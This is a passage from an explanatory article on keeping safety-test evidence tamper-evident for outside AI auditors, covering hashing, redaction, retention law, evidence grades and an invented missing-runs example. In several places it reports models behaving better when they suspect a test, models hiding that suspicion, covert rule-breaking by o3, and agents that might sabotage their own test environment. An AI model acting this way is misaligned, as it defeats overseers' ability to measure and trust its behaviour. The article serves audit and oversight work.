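Internal messages are more contentious. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale group that traced OpenAI's agents on outside websites, objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's Slack, the chat system its staff use. Slack is useful for custody because engineers write in it while they work. If an engineer wrote "third run looks clean, use that one", an auditor would know to look for two earlier runs missing from the evidence file. The same channels hold personal remarks and business plans,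 so a company has grounds to refuse unlimited access. It could still let the auditor search the channels of the teams that run safety tests.

Conversations with staff can also expose missing records, but Apollo's terms make the most useful conversations harder to have. An engineer with doubts about a test might approach an assessor privately, but unless the engineer is on the approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but an engineer worried about a manager may not want anyone to make that request.

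### Whose laptop the auditor uses

Developers want auditors to work on company devices because every copy held elsewhere is another that could be stolen. Attackers have also targeted evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses.

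Because the company under examination administers the laptop, it could read the auditor's draft findings, see which transcripts the auditor keeps opening, and prepare answers. In principle, it could also change what a search returns. The contract should forbid the company from monitoring the auditor's work except for stated security reasons, and require it to log any monitoring it does.

The auditor also needs to leave with a record of the evidence, such as the Merkle root of the whole evidence file. If every file stays on the laptop and the laptop stays with the developer, the auditor cannot later show that the evidence has changed. The root is only 64 characters long, so the auditor could copy it onto paper. If the records contain salts, the root reveals no trade secrets, so a developer has little reason to refuse.

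### Keeping the auditor's tests secret

An auditor's questions become much less useful if the developer trains a model on them, whether deliberately or by including old logs in the training data. Secure hardware can hide the questions from the developer, but most audits will have to rely on contract terms.

One such term is zero data retention, under which the developer's server deletes each prompt and answer after use. OpenAI offers it to evaluators "where needed". But deletion destroys the developer's copy of the exchange, which double recording relies on. The developer can keep a salted hash of each exchange when it deletes the text. If the two sides later disagree about an answer, the evaluator can produce the transcript and its salt, and the developer can check them against the hash.

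Embedded assessors have a harder time keeping their tests private from the developer. Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models, but it will do so on OpenAI's equipment. An auditor in that position should assume that the developer has seen every question it uses, and keep similar, unused questions in reserve for the next audit. The contract should also bar the developer from training on the tests. Compliance is hard to verify, but if a model does much better on the old questions than on the reserve, the auditor would have good reason to suspect a breach.

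Secrecy lets the auditor cheat too, by changing the pass mark after seeing the results. To rule this out, the auditor can give the developer a hash of the questions and scoring rules before the test, and reveal the questions and rules later to a referee if the developer disputes the result.

### Who keeps a sealed copy, and for how long

Neither Transluce's published terms nor the AI Evaluator Forum's letter says who keeps the evidence after the assessors leave. This omission is serious because people usually question a safety claim after something has gone wrong, perhaps a year after the audit. By then the developer may have deleted its old logs, as most companies routinely do. Non-disclosure agreements often also require the recipient to destroy all confidential material when the work ends, including the only copy outside the developer's control.

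The contract can instead have a third party, such as a law firm or a data storage company, hold an encrypted copy, with the key split so that the developer and the auditor must open it together. A referee should hold a spare of the developer's part so that the developer can't block access by refusing to cooperate. Transcripts are easy to store, since the 2.6 billion tokens in the earlier example would take up roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Checkpoints are much larger and far more valuable to a thief, so it makes sense for the developer to keep them and for the auditor to hold their hashes.

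The evidence should be kept for at least as long as anyone uses the model, plus enough years for an investigation. The developer should suspend routine deletion from the day the auditor is appointed. Transcripts of real customer conversations need a shorter retention period or separate storage, since privacy law may require the developer to erase them.

### What the developer may black out

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are reasonable grounds for redaction, but a broad enough redaction clause would also cover any embarrassing fact. For example, a right to redact "non-public information" would let a developer redact almost anything, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public.

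Of the companies' published terms, Anthropic's October terms reserve the narrowest rights for the company. Anthropic gave up the power to veto METR's reports and may require redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. A contract should state that ordinary logs do not become privileged just because a lawyer asked for them. Otherwise, a company could have its lawyers commission the analysis of an incident and then withhold all of it.

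OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce faces a further restriction, since it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model, so a public report could be accurate about every released model and still omit the most important one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, will receive the full version.

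Delaying publication can have the same effect as redaction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but the contract needs to set an end date for it. Otherwise, the developer could still be fixing the problem, with the findings unpublished, when it replaces the model.

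### METR's redaction summary statements

To address hidden redactions, METR has developed a redaction summary statement, which it places at the top of a report to tell readers whether the company removed anything that mattered to the conclusions. Custody forms have a similar column, where the person passing on the evidence records any damage to the seal.

In the August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, METR states that, apart from places marked in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Wijk and colleagues had given OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

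Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. They wrote, "No redactions were made to our review," and added that they had changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new terms, and they based it solely on the company's internal report.

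If Anthropic had used its veto to block the review, the public would have seen neither the review nor the statement. A reader who finds ten published reviews with clean statements therefore cannot tell whether an eleventh was blocked. Auditors can make blocked reviews detectable by announcing each engagement when it starts, just as evaluators can register runs before making them.

The statements can also disclose heavy redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to take most of the reasoning on trust. Cotra warned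 about this situation in September, arguing that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment.

Redaction rights did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

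The reliability of a redaction summary depends on how much of the original the auditor can see. For its first review of this kind, METR (2025) saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, reviewing the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again read the unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria. If the developer removes something before the auditor gets access, the auditor can't know whether it was important, and even an honest auditor will report no problem.

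Hashing would make these statements easier to check later. The auditor can hash each redacted passage with a separate salt and print the hash in its place. A regulator or court that eventually obtains the passage and the salt can then confirm that the developer removed exactly that text.

### Who signs for completeness

An auditor often has to take someone's word on matters that no record settles, such as whether anyone ran a test on a machine outside the usual system. A signed assurance at least identifies who gave it. METR has asked for written assurances of this kind about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

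Many assurances are too vague to be useful. "To the best of our knowledge, the file is complete in all material respects" omits who checked and where they looked. A better assurance might read: "Between July 1 and September 30 we started 1,340 runs of this test on any version of the model. The file contains 1,300. The attached list explains the other 40." The auditor can check those numbers against the run counter, and if they are false, the signatory would struggle to explain the error as a difference of interpretation.

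The assurance should be signed by the engineer who searched the systems, who knows what the search covered, and by an executive who can bind the company. It should list the systems searched, the people asked, any records known to be lost, and everyone who could have changed the files. As in the Russian doping case, the contract can make the developer answerable for false records, no matter who altered them.

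Apollo's agreement uses signed assurances for another purpose, which is to confirm what employees say in conversation. The parties call these assurances attestations, but a person makes them, not a chip. Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI if an employee makes a mistake or Apollo mishears a remark. It also lets OpenAI keep true but awkward testimony out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it may not reveal what OpenAI declined to confirm.

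### When the two sides disagree

A company might refuse to give an assessor the scheduler log after the assessor finds a suspicious gap in the run numbers. In that case, Transluce would go first to its contact at OpenAI and then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or it would go straight to the committee. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for similar direct access to a company's board. A board committee is a better judge than the manager who refused, but it is still part of the company being assessed.

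An outside referee under a confidentiality agreement could decide such disputes without making secrets public. During a dispute, the contract should bar the developer from deleting the disputed records or ending the auditor's access. If the developer can end the contract at will, it can do so to avoid answering the auditor's questions.

Payment can also put pressure on an auditor, though less openly. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, although both accepted free computing. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what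 information evaluators should receive. Until funding is settled, the contract can fix the fee in advance and make it payable whatever the auditor finds. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to have funding they can count on after an unflattering report.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The summary must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not give auditors a right of access. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the redaction as far as it can and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention duty covers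 the full text of the published document, but not the transcripts on which the document relies.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. The ban may also apply to a false assurance given to an auditor, because it isn't limited to public statements.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep those records until five years after they stopped deploying the model. Lawmakers then rewrote the act to follow California's law, and the version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 does not appear to include these requirements. Like California's law, it mainly covers published frameworks, incident reports and truthful statements,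 and it leaves developers and auditors to agree on access privately.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the longest retention period, at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to document their model evaluations and results, keep the documentation for that period, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They also agree, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators and give them adequate access. The code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act,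 whose duties for these models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026, and can fine a company that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information.

California's law, New York's law and the EU code contain no rules on custody, so none of them requires a developer to hash a transcript, give an outsider a copy, number its runs or record who could have edited the results. A developer could delete every transcript the day after publishing its summary and still comply with California's retention rule, provided it kept the unredacted summary.

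The first Illinois auditors in 2028 may want to examine tests from 2027. A developer that expects such an audit should have its sealing and retention terms in place before those tests begin, because an audit requirement does not itself preserve the records.

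## Grading a finished evidence file

Once the developer has handed over the evidence file, the auditor has to tell readers how far to trust it. Courts usually admit evidence with gaps and let the jury give it less weight. Readers of an audit report have no witnesses to question, so the auditor has to make that judgment for them and explain it. Two scales published in 2026 help with this, one for grading the audit as a whole and one for grading the records behind it.

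### Assurance levels for the audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Higher levels take longer and need deeper access, but the levels differ mainly in how much developer dishonesty the auditor's conclusion could withstand.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor assumes about deception | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; queries to several versions of the model, plus written statements from the company | The company's statements are largely true | Any deliberate concealment |
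| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, staff interviews | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled areas are typical | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company may cheat, but the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply chain, or collusion among several parties |
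| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company has ample resources and will take any chance to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of, and unknown flaws in established cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but would still know little about the rest of the company. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the model in service is the one examined. This can expose a developer that reports only its favourable results, if the auditor happens to sample an area where it left out unfavourable ones. The auditor would probably still miss a whole second system that the developer kept secret.

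Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

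Only AAL-1 had been through early pilots by then. The paper derives its levels from financial auditing and arms control, and describes them as preliminary sketches. The last column of the table is therefore a reasoned expectation. Measuring it would require planting deceptions and counting how many the auditors at each level caught.

### Evidence grades for the records

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each record from 0 to 3 by the strongest tampering it would expose. In their scheme, the provider is the company that supplies the AI agent, and the operator is whoever runs it.

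| Grade | The record | Tampering that stays undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | Anything, including changes by the agent |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records whose hashes an outside witness holds | A record that the provider invented before sealing it |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware, or with a proof of the computation | A successful attack on the hardware or its signing keys |

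In a safety test, the developer is often both provider and operator. Its ordinary logs are then grade 1 evidence, which protects the auditor against the model but not against anyone at the company. Deeper access doesn't raise the grade. Even an auditor who can inspect every weight still has grade 1 evidence if the developer can edit the logs the auditor works from.

A file gets the lowest grade of any record that its conclusion depends on. Suppose the transcripts are grade 2, because the auditor received their hashes on the day of the test, but the total number of runs comes from a grade 1 spreadsheet on the developer's server. The failure rate is calculated from both, so it is a grade 1 finding. The developer could easily have prevented this by sending the auditor the list of planned runs before the test.

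The grades don't measure completeness, so Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for a separate statement of scope with each important record. The statement gives the population the record came from, whether the observation finished, and what was left out and why. Without it, a record can support conclusions only about its own contents, whatever its grade.

They also grade the auditor from 0 to 3 on independence from the developer, and again on whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. They want auditors to publish all three grades because audits with the same overall grade can differ widely. In their calculations, two audits with an overall grade of 1 had a 0% and a 51.6% chance of exposing the type of fault they were worst at finding.

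The order of the evidence grades is well supported, because each grade adds a protection to the one below. The percentages are much less well supported, because Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs themselves and say that the results aren't evidence about any real agent. In one case, an internal audit team using an AI auditor from the same model family as the agent exposed 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but this figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7% when Ghanem and Al-Bander varied two of the inputs.

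Their calculation at first gave grade 3 no advantage over grade 2, because none of the four faults it covered involved fabricated records. When they added that fault, every audit with evidence of grade 2 or below scored zero in the worst case. So the case for paying for attested hardware depends almost entirely on whether the auditor thinks the developer might fabricate records.

The paper reports only one outside use of the scale, by a company that sells verification services and graded its own records, and notes that a grade a company gives itself is not independent. It proposes planting known faults in test agents and seeing which audits find them, which would be the first real test of the scale.

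### Sixty missing runs: an invented example

Every number in this example is invented. A developer claims that its model gives dangerous help in fewer than 3% of runs of a test. The developer registered 2,000 runs with the auditor beforehand, has delivered 1,940 transcripts, and reports 39 failures. The transcripts match their hashes, and the auditor agrees that 39 of them show failures.

The obvious calculation is 39 / 1,940, or 2.01%. This assumes that the 60 missing runs went about as well as the others, which would be false if somebody removed them because they went badly. The auditor should instead work out the two extremes. If none of the missing runs failed, the rate over all registered runs is

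39 / 2,000 = 1.95%

and if all of them failed, it is

(39 + 60) / 2,000 = 4.95%

The threshold lies between the two. Three percent of 2,000 is 60 failures, so the developer's claim is false if 21 or more of the missing runs failed. That would be 35% of the missing runs, about 17 times the failure rate in the delivered transcripts. Random loss would be very unlikely to produce a rate that high, but an engineer who read the runs first could easily have produced it by removing failures.

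The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, addresses missing evidence in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. An auditor who cannot examine some of the chosen items asks whether the conclusion would change if all of them were wrong. If it wouldn't, the auditor need not examine them. If it would, the auditor looks for other evidence. Either way, the auditor considers why the items are unavailable and what that implies about the risk of fraud and the integrity of management.

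The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, publishes stricter wording, which counts an item as an error if the auditor cannot test it by any suitable method. Applying that mechanically here would give 4.95% and count against the developer. A range is more accurate, because the auditor doesn't know that any of the 60 failed.

Both rules concern samples that the auditor picked, but the reasoning works equally well for a full list of runs. With a 5% threshold, the missing runs couldn't change the answer and the auditor could accept the claim, while still asking where they went. With a 3% threshold, and no explanation, the finding should read something like this:

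> The developer registered 2,000 runs and gave us 1,940 transcripts, of which 39 show a failure. It has not accounted for the other 60 runs. The failure rate over all registered runs lies between 1.95% and 4.95%, so we cannot say whether it is below 3%.

### How a crash log changes the answer

Now suppose that the cloud operator keeps its own log of crashes, which the developer can't edit, and that this log shows all 60 runs stopping before the model received a prompt. Those runs tested nothing, so the auditor can leave them out of the total. The finding becomes:

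The cloud operator's log shows that 60 of the 2,000 registered runs stopped before the model received a prompt. Of the 1,940 completed runs, 39 failed (2.01%), which is below the 3% threshold.

The time of each crash matters because an agent that attacks its own test environment may crash it halfway through a run. Such a run could be one of the worst failures, so the auditor should treat the crash as unexplained unless the log shows an unrelated cause, such as a power cut.

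A log that explains only some of the missing runs may still be enough. The auditor drops the explained runs from the total and counts the unexplained ones as possible failures.

| Missing runs still unexplained | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Is the rate below 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.95% | 4.95% | Unknown |
| 20 | 1.99% | 3.01% | Unknown |
| 19 | 1.99% | 2.96% | Yes |
| 0 | 2.01% | 2.01% | Yes |

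The log therefore has to explain at least 41 of the 60.

All of these rates describe the runs that took place. A claim about how often the model would fail in future also has to allow for chance. With 39 failures in 1,940 runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the underlying rate is below about 2.6%, if the runs were independent. Counting around seven unexplained runs as failures would raise that upper limit to 3%, so a claim about future failures can tolerate far fewer gaps in the evidence than a claim about the runs that took place. The auditor should state which of the two claims the opinion covers.

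### Unqualified, qualified or withheld

AI auditors could borrow the fixed terms that financial auditors use for their opinions. An auditor who accepts the claim gives an unqualified opinion. PCAOB's *AS 3105* describes three alternatives. The auditor gives a qualified opinion to accept the claim except for a named problem, an adverse opinion to reject it, or a disclaimer to withhold an opinion. The international standard *ISA 705 (Revised)* has the same three.

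Because of the 60 unexplained runs, the auditor withholds an opinion on one test. If the developer's safety case relied on ten tests and the other nine were in order, the auditor could still give a qualified opinion on the whole case: "Except for the possible effect of the 60 missing runs on this test, the evidence supports the developer's claims." PCAOB requires the word "except" or "exception" and rules out "subject to" as too weak. The exception must also refer to the possible effect on the result. "Except for the limits on our access" would leave readers to guess how those limits might have affected it.

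An adverse opinion needs evidence that the claim is false. If the delivered transcripts had contained 70 failures, the failure rate would have been at least 3.5% whatever the missing runs contained, and the auditor should have reported that.

Some of the warning signs below come from PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* and an older PCAOB text, which list last-minute adjustments, employees with more access than their work requires, and documents that are missing or appear altered. The opinions are suggestions for AI evidence, and they apply when the auditor has asked about the problem and received no better answer.

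| Warning sign | Opinion it justifies |
|---|---|
| A few missing runs that could not change the conclusion | Unqualified, with the number stated |
| A hash mismatch in one copy, while a second copy held elsewhere is intact | Unqualified |
| Hashes that left the company weeks after the runs | Qualified |
| New scoring rules shortly before handover, with the old verdicts still available for most runs | Qualified |
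| Engineers who could edit the logs without needing to, and no outside copy | Qualified, or withheld if the whole claim depends on those logs |
| Missing runs that could reverse the conclusion | Withheld |
| A summary in place of the original transcripts | Withheld |
| Signs that somebody altered transcripts | Withheld for the whole file |
| Refusal to show the run counter or scheduler log | Withheld |

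A routine deletion policy does little to excuse missing evidence. The PCAOB accepts that a company's retention policy may make evidence about an uncertain matter unavailable to the auditor, but the auditor must still consider qualifying or withholding the opinion.

When a developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, meaning that the refusal counts against the developer. They cite the auditing standard *AS 3105* as a precedent, but for serious restrictions by the client that standard ordinarily prescribes only a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give an opinion. A disclaimer is probably the better default for AI too, because trade secrets and security give a developer many plausible reasons to refuse. The disclaimer has to be public, because the developer loses nothing by refusing if the auditor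 withholds an opinion in private.

Brundage and colleagues also want each report to state its scope, its assurance level, and anything it excluded and why. An opinion should lapse when the conditions behind it change, for instance when the developer replaces the model or its filters.

### What a perfect file leaves unproved

If the crash log explains every missing run and all the evidence is grade 3, the auditor knows that this model, under these settings, produced 1,940 transcripts, of which the scorer marked 39 as failures and 1,901 as passes. Showing that the model is safe to release takes several more steps. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit means only that irrelevant evidence is well attested.

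The scorer may miss some dangerous answers. If it recognises only two out of three, the 39 reported failures mean there were about 59 real ones, and the true rate is just over 3%. The auditor can check this by having experts read a random sample of the passes. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, then fewer than about 1% of the passes are wrong, at 95% confidence. That is at most 19 of the 1,901 passes, which keeps the total just under the threshold, whereas a sample of 100 wouldn't be enough to show this.

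The test may also be a poor measure of the danger. All 2,000 runs might repeat one blunt request in English, while a real attacker would rephrase it, split the task into harmless-looking parts and try again the next day. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that a test resembles real use, that the evaluator tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and that the safeguards were tested against a strong attack.

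Finally, the model may behave better because it recognises the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages where the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions (rule-breaking that it hid) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If recognising the test had the same proportional effect on the model in the invented example, its 2% failure rate would be nearly 4% in ordinary use. That figure is unreliable because the effect surely differs between models and tests, but it shows that this error could be larger than any the 60 missing runs were likely to cause.

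A sealed transcript shows a model's suspicion only if the model writes it down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model, which found signs of unstated suspicion in 6.5% of cases and stated suspicion in 0.8%. To find the unstated suspicion, the researchers had to examine the model's internal activity, which most evidence files don't include.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports a related finding from Transluce that models given the same tasks answered more cautiously when they believed the user worked at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't think it is being watched. Jacob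 Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both these samples and tests that look for problems in advance, and the same custody rules would work for both.

### Is custody worth the auditor's time?

Even a perfect file leaves a lot open, so auditors might do better to spend their time on the tests. Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a good benchmark result may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. On this view, outside investigators should act more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence in many different ways, and publishing as much of it as they can.

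Auditors are also scarce. Chiodo tells Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and an auditor who spends a week reconciling run numbers has a week less to talk to engineers. Developers could also pursue high evidence grades because they are easier to achieve than safe models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that audits could turn into box-ticking.

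The objection is convincing against measures that take a lot of work. Spending months building attested hardware makes little sense for a test that measures the wrong thing. The objection is much weaker against run counters, hashes and outside copies, since software does nearly all of that work and the auditor only has to check the result.

Poor records can also take more of an investigator's time than custody rules would. Cotra and the other investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to spend part of their six days on site working out how many transcripts were missing. With a numbered list of runs, they would have known much of this before they arrived.

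The science of AI safety evaluation is immature, which is one reason to take more care of the records. If somebody builds a better scorer next year, an auditor can use it to regrade this year's transcripts, but only if the developer kept them intact and recorded which model checkpoint produced each one. Medical researchers reanalyse old trial data in the same way.

The auditor can save time by asking whether each custody problem could change the conclusion. In the invented example, the 60 missing runs are worth several days of work, while a missing end time on one ordinary transcript needs only a line in the appendix. An auditor should also look at the test before checking the file. If the test couldn't support the developer's claim even with perfect records, the auditor can say so on the first day, have the developer seal what it has, and spend the rest of the audit on a better test.
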